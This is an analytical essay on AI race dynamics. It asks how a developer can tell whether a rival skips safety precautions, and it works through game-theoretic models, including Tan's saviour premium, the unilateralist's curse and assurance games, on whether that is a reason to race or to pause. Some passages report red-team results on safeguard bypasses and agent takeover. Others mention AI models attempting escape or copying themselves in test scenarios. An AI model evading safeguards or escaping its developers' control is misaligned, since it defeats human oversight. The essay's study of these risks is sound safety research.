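|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even when testers used a known trick for getting around safeguards |
| Building working attacks on software, step by step | Refused none of 10 tasks |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
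| Publicly known attacks that take over an agent | None succeeded |

Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own, but the model's resistance to takeover suggests that the company had done some security work that it didn't report. An observer who assumed the worst because Z.ai had published nothing would have been partly wrong.

The comparison with American models needs some care because CAISI tested those models with their developers' extra filters, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and never tested the service that Z.ai runs for customers. CAISI's approach is a fair test of what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do with it, especially since users can strip out the safeguards of any open-weight model. It is a less fair measure of how Z.ai runs its own service. Neither CAISI nor Gray Swan can learn from a finished model how its developer contained it during training.

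### Staff disclosures and intelligence

Employees are the best source on missing precautions because they know which tests the company skipped. But disclosures come from companies where employees can speak without much risk. Among the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. An absence of leaks may therefore mean that a company has nothing to hide or that its staff are frightened, while frequent leaks may reflect an unusual number of employees who care about safety. Those who speak out may also have a grievance or know only one team's work.

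Governments can collect information that a company never meant to release. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models. This accusation of copying isn't evidence that the companies do little safety testing. American companies could see some of the copying because the requests arrived at their own servers, but they would have no such record of a rival skipping a containment test. To learn about that, a spy agency would need an informant or access to the rival's network, and it would then be reluctant to reveal what it knew.

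Secret evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. In a joint report with a classified annex, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is plausible, since a hidden flaw might appear only in rare conditions. But someone who gives the warning too much weight will count bad test results against a Chinese model while ignoring good ones.

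### Why the evidence leans toward suspicion

Accusers often gain from their accusations. The House Homeland Security Committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and American developers would win customers if buyers came to distrust the Chinese ones. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, introduces a translated American think-tank report by saying that the report's various "security threats" serve to lobby for suppressing China. That introduction is partisan too, and an accuser who stands to gain may still be right. If the accuser would have said the same thing about a careful rival, the accusation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the estimate. Refusal rates that another laboratory can measure deserve more weight.

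A rival's secrecy may suggest carelessness, but how strongly depends on how much companies normally publish where the rival works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance that a rival is careless at 30%, then finds that the rival publishes no safety framework. Suppose also that 90% of careless companies publish none. In a country where careful companies nearly always publish one, perhaps 15% of them would not, and the probability that the rival is careless rises to 72%. Where companies answer to regulators and seldom publish such documents, perhaps 70% of careful companies would publish none, and the probability rises only to about 36%. The Future of Life Institute had this problem in mind when it gave its reviewers an account of Chinese regulation to read alongside the evidence.

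Analysts also have reason to emphasize worst cases, because missing a real danger usually damages a career more than exaggerating one. An analyst can protect their career and still be accurate by describing what a rival could be doing. The mistake occurs when a politician or executive reads this as what the rival is doing.

### The missile gap

The United States made this mistake about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two months later. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles two or three years after fielding its first ones. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

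Several pressures pushed the estimate of Soviet missiles upward. The US Air Force, which stood to receive more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. Soviet secrecy made it easy to fear the worst, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he kept the flights secret. The planes had also covered only part of the Soviet Union, so anyone who believed in the missiles could suppose that they were somewhere else.

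Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960 and soon covered far more ground. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead. The early estimate may have been roughly right about what Soviet factories could have produced, but it was wrong because Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of a clumsy first missile and wait for a better one.

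The United States continued a large build-up even after it knew that the missile gap was imaginary, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which was now really behind, built up its own forces in turn.

The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the Americans misjudged how many missiles their rival had, not how safely it handled them. If anything, an AI company's precautions are harder to judge, because satellites can't photograph a decision to skip a test the way they can photograph a launch pad.

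Alarming reports about a secretive rival can also be true. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation believable. American officials correctly suspected an accident at a secret weapons programme.

### Why a rival might take few precautions

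Suppose the evidence holds up and the rival really does skip precautions. What to do about it depends on the reason. A simple rule helps to separate the possibilities. A project takes a precaution when

reduction in the chance of disaster × how bad it considers the disaster > cost of the precaution

Rivals that skip the same precaution for different reasons look the same from outside. A project might expect a precaution to lower the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, count a disaster as a loss of 1,000, and count the delay from the precaution as a loss of 10. The expected benefit is 20, so the project takes the precaution. One rival might skip it because it thinks the risk is small and expects a reduction of only 0.8 points, which makes the benefit 8. Another might agree about the odds but care less about a disaster, counting it as a loss of 400, which also makes the benefit 8. A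 third might agree about both but be behind and under pressure, so that it counts the delay as a loss of 30.

| Explanation | What would point to it | What could help | What could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the risk is small | It skips even cheap precautions, but changes course when it sees new evidence | Sharing test results and incident reports | Threats, which make the evidence look like a tactic |
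| It cares less about the harm | It protects itself well and other people badly | Liability, sanctions or inspections | Slowing down alone and trusting it to follow |
| It is behind and under pressure | It takes cheap precautions and skips slow ones | A joint slowdown, or more time | Speeding up, which raises the cost of delay |

Mistral looks most like a company that thinks the risk is small. The Index's reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the most serious risks. But a company that didn't want to pay for precautions would also have reason to play down the risks. To tell the difference, someone would have to show Mistral good evidence of the risks and see whether anything changed.

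DeepSeek may be under pressure to catch up. CAISI (2026) estimated that its V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the leading models. AISI looked only at hacking tasks and found V4 Pro level with a model released five months earlier. A company that far behind might be tempted to skip a slow test, but the lag alone doesn't show that it did. Leading companies also face pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause, some of them citing competitors.

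None of the explanations applies to every project in a country. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, tests leading models in escape scenarios where they might copy themselves, and proposes ways to reduce several of the dangers it studies. It shows that Chinese researchers take these risks seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular Chinese company does.

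If a developer can't tell which explanation is right, it makes sense to start with a response that works under all of them, such as making precautions cheaper. Suppose the developer shares a testing tool that halves the cost in the example. The rival that doubts the risk and the rival that cares less would each face a cost of 5 for a benefit of 8, and the rival under pressure would face a cost of 15 for a benefit of 20, so all three would now take the precaution. The developer should still check that the tool doesn't also help the rival build more capable models.

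### Costly acts and cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when making it costs nothing and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Careful and careless companies both say they take safety seriously, so the statement hardly distinguishes them. Suppose 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would say it. If a company seemed 50% likely to be careful beforehand, hearing the statement raises that estimate to about 51%. If the company instead does something expensive that 30% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones would do, the estimate rises from 50% to 75%.

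In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that an act can reveal a hidden quality when it costs less to those who have the quality than to those who lack it. Expense alone isn't enough to show that a company is careful, since a rich one could spend heavily on a safety institute and carry on as before. Delaying a product is more revealing, because a company that sees little danger gets nothing back for the lost sales.

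Suppose a company that releases open-weight models removes material about cyberattacks from its training data, and its next model scores lower on hacking tests as a result. A company that cared only about rankings would not do this. The precaution is also sensible for an open-weight model, because users can strip out refusals fairly easily, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it.

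Even so, the signal would be weaker than it looks. Most customers don't buy a model to attack computers, so the company might lose little business by giving up those points. The removal might also benefit the company by making foreign governments less likely to restrict the model. Outsiders could test only the released model, so they would have to rely on the company's own account of how much capability it had given up.

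Outsiders can measure how dangerous a released model still is. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks, at about $42 per successful attack. It refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to trick it into complying. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5, while anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whatever precautions Moonshot took in training, it released a very capable hacking tool whose use it can't restrict. Keeping the weights private would have been a strong signal of care, because Moonshot would have given up one of the main reasons customers choose its models.

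## The argument that a careless rival is a reason to race

A developer that decides a rival really is careless may conclude that it should hurry. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If we wait, the rival will deploy its own advanced AI.
2. The rival's precautions are worse than ours.
3. Racing will not make ours much worse.
4. If we arrive first, the disaster that the rival would have caused will not happen.
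5. So the more careless the rival is, the more reason we have to hurry.

This argument is appealing partly because a developer could accept it while expecting to gain nothing from winning and wanting only to avoid a disaster.

### Who has argued this way

The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a version of the argument in 1939. When he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, he at first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, and this set off the British bomb project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, add that he later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat.

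Anthropic makes a related argument today. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call its strategy a "calculated bet". They argue that if someone is going to build powerful AI anyway, companies that care about safety should be among the leaders rather than leave the field to less careful developers. This claim is more modest than the one above, because a company can stay at the frontier without being first. The benefits they list, such as research on the most capable models and influence over policy and industry norms, don't depend on winning.

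The finance researcher David Tan gives three company heads as examples in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Dario Amodei argued that Anthropic had to be at the frontier to have influence over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to what he saw as misaligned AI from OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that democratic AGI led by the United States was the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan reads all three as claims to be better at safety, but Altman's remark is mostly about who should control AI. An authoritarian government could test its models thoroughly and still use them to oppress people, so evidence about its testing would hardly affect Altman's argument.

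All three men had called for a slowdown by September 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Amodei's call came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quoted Amodei as writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He was discussing a speed limit that rival countries would also accept, so he could still think a developer should hurry if its rival refused.

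### Tan's model

Tan first published the model in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two sides compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. If the leader's AI is safe, the leader takes the whole prize and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer the same disaster. Five quantities describe the choice:

- p is the chance that we would deploy safely
- q is the chance that the rival would deploy safely
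- V is the value of the prize
- D is the loss that each side suffers in a disaster
- I is the leader's investment cost

The leader expects pV − (1 − p)D − I. The follower pays nothing and wins nothing, but it still suffers if the leader's AI goes wrong, so it expects −(1 − q)D. Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage of leading = pV − I + D(p − q)

The first part, pV − I, is ordinary profit. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. When we lead instead of the rival, the chance of disaster falls from 1 − q to 1 − p, a reduction of p − q, and avoiding a disaster is worth D. If the rival is safer than we are, the premium is negative, which is a reason to let the rival go first.

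When p equals q, the last term is zero, so D drops out of the formula. A disaster is then equally likely whoever leads, so its size doesn't affect whether either side prefers to lead or follow. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In the AGI model, waiting doesn't protect a side from disaster, because the other side deploys anyway.

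As an invented example, let V be 100, D 400, I 10, p 0.7 and q 0.6. The profit is 60 and the saviour premium is 40, so leading beats following by 100. The leader still expects to lose 60, and leads only because a follower would expect to lose 160.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a side will race even though it expects to lose by deploying. If both sides have a 0.7 chance of deploying safely, and the other numbers stay the same, the region runs from a prize of about 14 to one of about 186. Below 14, the prize is too small to justify leading. Above 186, the side expects to gain by deploying. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 357 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone from racing.

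An outsider who counted both sides' losses would want a prize of at least 357 before anyone deployed, even with D at 400. Tan suggests two ways to make the competitors equally cautious. One is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, 48% in this case. The other is to make the leader liable for twice the loss D if its AI is unsafe. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money against a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still help.

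### When bad news strengthens the motive to lead

The formula gives different answers for news about the rival and news about the technology.

| What we learn | p | q | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.7 | 0.6 | 100 |
| The rival is more careless than we thought | 0.7 | 0.4 | 180 |
| The rival's models are less safe, and ours are too, by half as much | 0.6 | 0.4 | 130 |
| The technology is more dangerous for both of us | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80 |

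A general condition follows. If our chance of deploying safely falls by a and the rival's falls by b, the advantage of leading changes by

bD − a(V + D)

This is positive when a/b is less than D/(V + D). With V at 100 and D at 400, the threshold is 0.8, so bad news about the rival strengthens the motive to lead unless our own estimate falls by at least 80% as much as the rival's.

A report that the rival skips its tests lowers q and leaves p unchanged, so it always strengthens the motive to race. An escape attempt by the rival's model may weaken that motive, depending on how much the evidence also applies to our own model. News that lowers p and q equally always weakens the motive, because it makes us less likely to win a usable prize and leaves the gap between p and q the same.

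The threshold rises with the size of the disaster. It is 0.5 if the disaster is as bad as the prize is good, and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad. A developer that is very worried about catastrophe will therefore treat more kinds of bad news as a reason to hurry. Tan similarly concludes that those most concerned about the risk and about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race.

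News that weakens the motive to race may not remove it. In the example, if p fell to 0.1 and q to zero, leading would still be better than following by 40, although disaster would be nearly certain. This strange recommendation comes from assuming that somebody will deploy whatever happens, which leaves out the chance that the rival would also stop. If nobody deployed and both sides got zero, the leader would be better off than with the loss of 60 it expected at the start.

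Tan also infers that a warning disaster, a limited accident that frightens people, will not slow the race by itself. It might convince everyone that D is larger than they had thought, but D cancels out when the sides are equally safe. If each side thinks it is safer than the other, a larger D speeds both up. In the example, raising D from 400 to 600 raises the advantage of leading from 100 to 120. Tan allows that such an accident could help if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

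This argument is convincing when the news is about how bad a disaster would be. But an accident usually also shows that disasters are more likely than people thought, which lowers p and q. If D rises to 600 while p and q both fall by 0.2, the advantage of leading stays at 100. So a warning doesn't necessarily speed up the race, even among developers who think they are safer. In this model, the warning doesn't stop them from racing either, because leading is still better than following.

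### Whether the developer really is safer

The saviour premium depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody can measure well. In the example, every 0.01 by which a developer overrates its own safety adds 5 to the apparent advantage of leading. An honest developer could easily make this mistake, because it knows about all of its own precautions but only about its rival's published or leaked ones.

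Two competitors can each believe they are the safer one, but at most one of them is right. Suppose each puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 0.7 and the other's at 0.6, when both chances are really 0.6. Each then estimates the advantage of winning at 100, but the true advantage is 50, all of it from the prize.

The case for racing can be public-spirited or selfish. A developer that cared only about the common good would value the prize equally whoever won it, so its advantage from leading would be (p − q)(V + D) − I, which is 40 in the original example. The other 60 comes from wanting the prize for itself. If the two sides are equally safe, the public-spirited advantage falls to −10, while the selfish one is still 50. A company in this position would still want to race, and it might not notice that its stated reason had disappeared.

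A developer can be safer than a careless rival and still be unsafe. At 0.7, the developer in the example still has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

#### The unilateralist's curse

Overconfidence has more effect when several developers can each act alone. Suppose everyone in a group wants what is best for all, and each person can take an action that affects the rest and will do so if they judge it beneficial. If the action is harmful, the harm occurs as soon as one person wrongly judges it beneficial, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

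In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 79% with nine. Similarly, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth the price (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

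The saviour premium and the unilateralist's curse are different problems, although Tan says that the first puts the second into mathematical form. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but the argument for racing is that it matters who goes first. The saviour premium would tempt even a single developer with perfectly accurate estimates, whereas the curse matters because estimates are inaccurate. If several developers each estimate how much safer they are than the others, the one that races hardest has probably overestimated.

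The suggested remedy is for a developer to assume, before acting, that it is the most optimistic member of the group, and to ask what its estimate is worth in that case. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. The group could instead pool its evidence or vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. A conference in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming it.

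*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse is a problem and defends people who act without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a possible counterexample to their own view, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers would presumably have objected. They reply that such successes may be more memorable than the failures.

A better answer from defenders of racing is that restraint works only if everyone practises it. If the careful developers defer to the group and the careless one doesn't, the careless one wins. This is a fair objection to voting with a rival that will ignore the result, but not to a developer lowering its own estimate of p, which requires no one else's cooperation.

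### Whether racing erodes the developer's own precautions

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so those willing to abandon safety may build it first. To beat such a rival, a careful developer needs to start with a large lead or skip some of the same precautions. The paper also warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

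Tan includes a formula for how safety improves with time:

chance of deploying safely = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research pays off. Each additional month helps a little less than the one before. If a developer would reach 0.7 with all the time it had planned, cutting that time by a quarter lowers the result to just under 0.6, which is no better than the rival in the example. Cutting the time by half lowers the result to 0.45, and following then becomes better than leading even for a selfish developer. The formula is only a convenient guess at how safety research works, but it suggests that a little haste could use up a lead of 0.1.

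*Against racing to AGI* gives a more concrete reason to expect this. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Much of safety work is also testing models for danger, and a test is of little value to a developer that has too much to lose by stopping when it finds any.

Some supporters of racing think faster progress helps safety. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need capable models to study, and capable models can do some of the research themselves. This is a serious point, but it supports having better models more than rushing from one to the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some dangers need laws or agreements between states, which better models can't produce on their own.

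People inside these companies seem to feel competitive pressure. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition and lack of time shape what the company does. They still defend taking part. Their position is consistent, but it means that a company making this bet should lower its estimate of its own safety to account for how competition weakens its precautions.

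### Whether arriving first prevents the rival's disaster

A careless rival that loses the race can still deploy an unsafe model a few months later. Tan's model excludes this by ending the game at the first deployment. Without that assumption, racing could make things worse. If we deploy with a 70% chance of safety, the rival then deploys with a 60% chance, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both deployments are safe is 42%. If we stay out, the chance that the rival's deployment is safe is 60%.

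So the developer has to explain how reaching AGI first would stop the rival. The usual answer is that the first AGI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow win would be enough. AI that could overpower today's militaries might not overpower a competitor whose own AI was only slightly behind, and catching up is usually easier than extending a lead.

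The follower can also steal the leader's work. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level would withstand a determined operation by a powerful state. Observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025. A thief who copied a model's weights would get its capabilities without the leader's monitoring, containment or staff. The careful developer would then have hastened the deployment it was racing to prevent.

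A state that expected to lose the race might sabotage the leader's data centres or even attack them with missiles, which would also cancel the lead.

Proponents of racing sometimes reply that AI will soon speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a huge one. That could happen, and it would answer the objection about narrow wins. But the leader would gain control over others only if it kept control of its own models while they were changing faster than ever. A developer that expects to win because of rapid self-improvement should therefore also account for it when estimating p.

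A model that does exactly what its owner wants can still be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the owner might misuse it, a frightened state might start a war to prevent its use, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control of their institutions.

A leader could also help without dominating, by developing defences, publishing its safety methods or persuading governments to require them, as Askell and Carlsmith hope a company at the frontier can do. If such help raised the rival's chance of deploying safely from 0.6 to 0.9, both deployments would go well 63% of the time, slightly better than if we had stayed out. This is a more plausible way for a careful leader to do good than winning outright. But it requires the leader to share what it knows, which is hard in a race because racing encourages secrecy.

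### How the rival reacts to being raced

The formula treats q as a fixed fact about the rival, but a rival that sees us speed up may cut its own precautions further. Suppose that if we hold back, the rival is certain to win and has a 60% chance of deploying safely. If we race, we have a 60% chance of winning, but our own chance of deploying safely falls from 70% to 60%, and the pressure lowers the rival's from 60% to 50%. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then 0.6 × 60% plus 0.4 × 50%, or 56%, compared with 60% if we hold back. Racing therefore makes a disaster more likely, even though we are more careful than the rival at either pace. If racing had changed neither side's precautions, it would have raised the chance of a safe outcome to 66%.

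The reaction could be worst near the end of the race. Tan describes how a side might release an unsafe system early if it learns that its opponent is about to deploy, because it would otherwise lose everything. A careless rival seems especially likely to do this.

Racing can also turn a country that was not racing into a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, and that acting as if they were could convince each side that the other would never hold back. Rotblat's fear shows how this can happen when an opponent is hard to observe. He helped to start the British project because he feared a German programme that was less of a threat than he had supposed.

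Defenders can answer that some rivals will race whatever anyone else does. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on that case because, it argues, no actor is certain to race. But in one of its payoff tables, a side facing a racing opponent does better by racing, with a payoff of 1, than by holding back, with a payoff of 0. The argument for racing is therefore strongest against a rival that is careless because it doesn't believe in the danger or doesn't care about the harm, and that would keep the same pace if we slowed down. It is much weaker against a rival that is careless because it is behind, since speeding up gives that rival another reason to skip its tests.

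## The argument that a shared danger is a reason to hold back

The case for racing assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever the developer does. If the rival might also wait, the same bad news can support the opposite conclusion:

1. The evidence lowers every project's chance of deploying advanced AI safely.
2. Winning the race is worth nothing if the win ends in disaster.
3. Rivals can see the evidence too.
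4. So each side would rather that nobody raced than win the race itself.
5. So each side does best by holding back, provided it expects the other to hold back as well.

The argument works even if every developer is self-interested, but only if the danger is large enough for the fourth step to hold. In the payoffs from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, suppose again that the prize is worth 100, each side loses 400 in a disaster and the leader invests 10. A developer that is more than 82% sure of deploying safely expects to gain by leading, so it would race even if its rival were certain to wait. Below 82%, it would prefer that nobody deploy, and it faces an assurance game.

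Tan doesn't think this helps the competitors. In his view, models of mutual restraint describe the choice before a race begins, and once it is under way each side should assume the other will accelerate. But OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn of 2026. Since a rival can stop in the middle of a race, the developer needs to estimate how likely that is.

### How sure a developer has to be

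Let r be the probability that the rival waits if the developer waits. This is a bet on reciprocation, meaning that a rival stops or slows because the other side did. If both wait, nobody deploys and each gets 0. If only the developer waits, the rival deploys, and the developer suffers the disaster with probability 1 − q, where q is the rival's chance of deploying safely. So

value of waiting = −(1 − r)(1 − q)D

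At the start of the example, the developer's own chance of deploying safely, p, is 0.7 and q is 0.6. Leading has an expected loss of 60. A rival that deploys alone imposes an expected loss of 0.4 × 400, or 160. Waiting therefore beats leading when (1 − r) × 160 is less than 60, which means that r has to be above 62.5%. In general, the minimum is

r = 1 − (expected loss from leading ÷ expected loss if only the rival deploys)

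| What the developer learns | p | q | Loss from leading | Loss if only the rival deploys | Minimum r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.7 | 0.6 | 60 | 160 | 62.5% |
| The technology is more dangerous for both | 0.5 | 0.4 | 160 | 240 | 33% |
| The rival is more careless than it thought | 0.7 | 0.4 | 60 | 240 | 75% |
| The rival's models are less safe, and its own are too, by half as much | 0.6 | 0.4 | 110 | 240 | 54% |

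Bad news about the technology makes both leading and waiting look worse, but it lowers the value of leading proportionally more, so the developer can justify taking a bigger risk on the rival. Bad news about the rival alone makes waiting look more dangerous and doesn't change the value of leading.

In the last row, the same news raises the advantage of leading over following from 100 to 130, so a developer that was sure the rival would deploy would have more reason to hurry. But a developer that thought the rival might wait would need less confidence in that than before to hold back. With these payoffs, bad news about a rival's models lowers the minimum r as long as the developer's own chance of safety falls by more than 30% as much as the rival's. At exactly 30%, such as when the rival's falls by 0.2 and the developer's by 0.06, the losses are 90 and 240, and the minimum is still 62.5%.

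Carelessness may also lower r itself. Suppose the developer starts with r at 70% and waits, then learns that the rival skips its tests. This raises the minimum to 75%, which is already enough to make the developer race. If the developer also decides that a company that skips tests is unlikely to stop for anyone, r might fall to 50%. If the report also describes an escape attempt, and the evidence carries over by half, the minimum is only 54%. The developer should then wait if r has fallen to 60%, but not if it has fallen to 50%.

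These thresholds depend on valuing a joint wait at 0. If both sides used the time to make a safe deployment likely, and each valued that at 50, the starting threshold would fall from 62.5% to 48%. If each side instead lost 20 in benefits by waiting, the threshold would rise to 71%. Delay can also add to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having the current one in use. If nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, a slower pace just leaves a dangerous model in use for longer.

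The calculation also assumes that a developer that races will certainly finish first. If it had only a 60% chance of beating a racing rival, racing would less reliably keep the rival from deploying, and the starting threshold would be about 50%.

A rival can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that slowed all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describe a scenario rather than a measured risk. Still, rivals may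 respond to a developer's restraint without fully matching it.

### When restraint is stable

Abraham and colleagues give a general condition for when two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a coordination game. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a country that holds back still wins against one that races, and c the shared cost of a disaster. Holding back together is stable when

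(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by racing alone, which is 2 with the earlier numbers (A at 10, B at 2 and x at 25%). Reducing this gain can also satisfy the condition, even without frightening news. If the countries agreed to share the benefits so that second place was worth 6, the gain would fall to 1, and a shared cost of 1.5 would be enough. It would also help if racing gave less of a head start.

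They also model countries that choose their pace again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. Suppose both promise to hold back, and both race from then on if either cheats. A country that cheats for one year benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives that year. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected gain falls from 2 to 0.2, and any shared harm above 0.2 makes the promise worth keeping. If the chance is 50%, the shared harm has to be above 1. So the threat of retaliation works best while AGI is still some way off, and it works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated.

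Commercial profits make this harder. If racing alone earned an extra 0.5 in each year that AGI didn't arrive, the required cost would rise from 0.2 to 0.65 in the first case. Companies that sell each new model on the way to AGI are always under this kind of pressure.

Roussel and colleagues calculate two thresholds, expressed as multiples of the value of a safe win. Below the lower threshold, two evenly matched states race. Between the thresholds, they are in an assurance game, which the paper calls the Trust world. Above the higher threshold, each state pauses whatever the other does.

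| Two evenly matched states | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| It is twice as uncertain who would win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The risk if a racing state wins is 30%, and racing is no faster | 0.3 | 3.1 |

News about the technology belongs in the last row. In the paper's formulas, taking more risk also makes a state faster. But an escape attempt shows that racing is more dangerous without making anyone faster, so it makes sense to hold speed constant. If the risk then doubles, a catastrophe doesn't have to be nearly as bad for a pause to be attractive.

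The outcome can be different when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both chose the same pace, and the first row otherwise applies. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. For catastrophes between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. The paper calls this world Subversion. It is a serious problem for the argument, since a rival that takes few precautions may well do so because it is behind. The leader's restraint then improves the rival's chance of winning but gives it no reason to stop. Above 3.7, though, both pause, and the laggard doesn't have to trust the leader, which would pause in any case.

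### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the usual assumptions behind racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

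If both assumptions are true, a state that falls behind has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the leader finishes its project. The leader can avoid this danger only if its adversaries don't understand what it is building, if it keeps the project secret, or if they think they can still win. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. Secrecy is probably impossible for such a large project, according to the paper. If adversaries think they can still win, the race is close, so the leader can't count on winning.

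The leader also has to control what it builds, and losing control seems most likely during the very rapid jump in capability that a decisive advantage would require. Even if the leader keeps control, a technology that can dominate foreign states could let the few people in charge of it dominate their own state. A state with an 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers would avoid all three only about half the time.

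This argument is strong against anyone who wants to race for military supremacy, but weaker against a company that races for profit and doesn't expect such supremacy. The danger of concentrated power is also not fully shared, since the people who would hold the power may not count it as a loss.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about an agreement partly because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation looks less plausible now. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says those companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The work inspectors would need to limit could be happening inside ordinary commercial firms.

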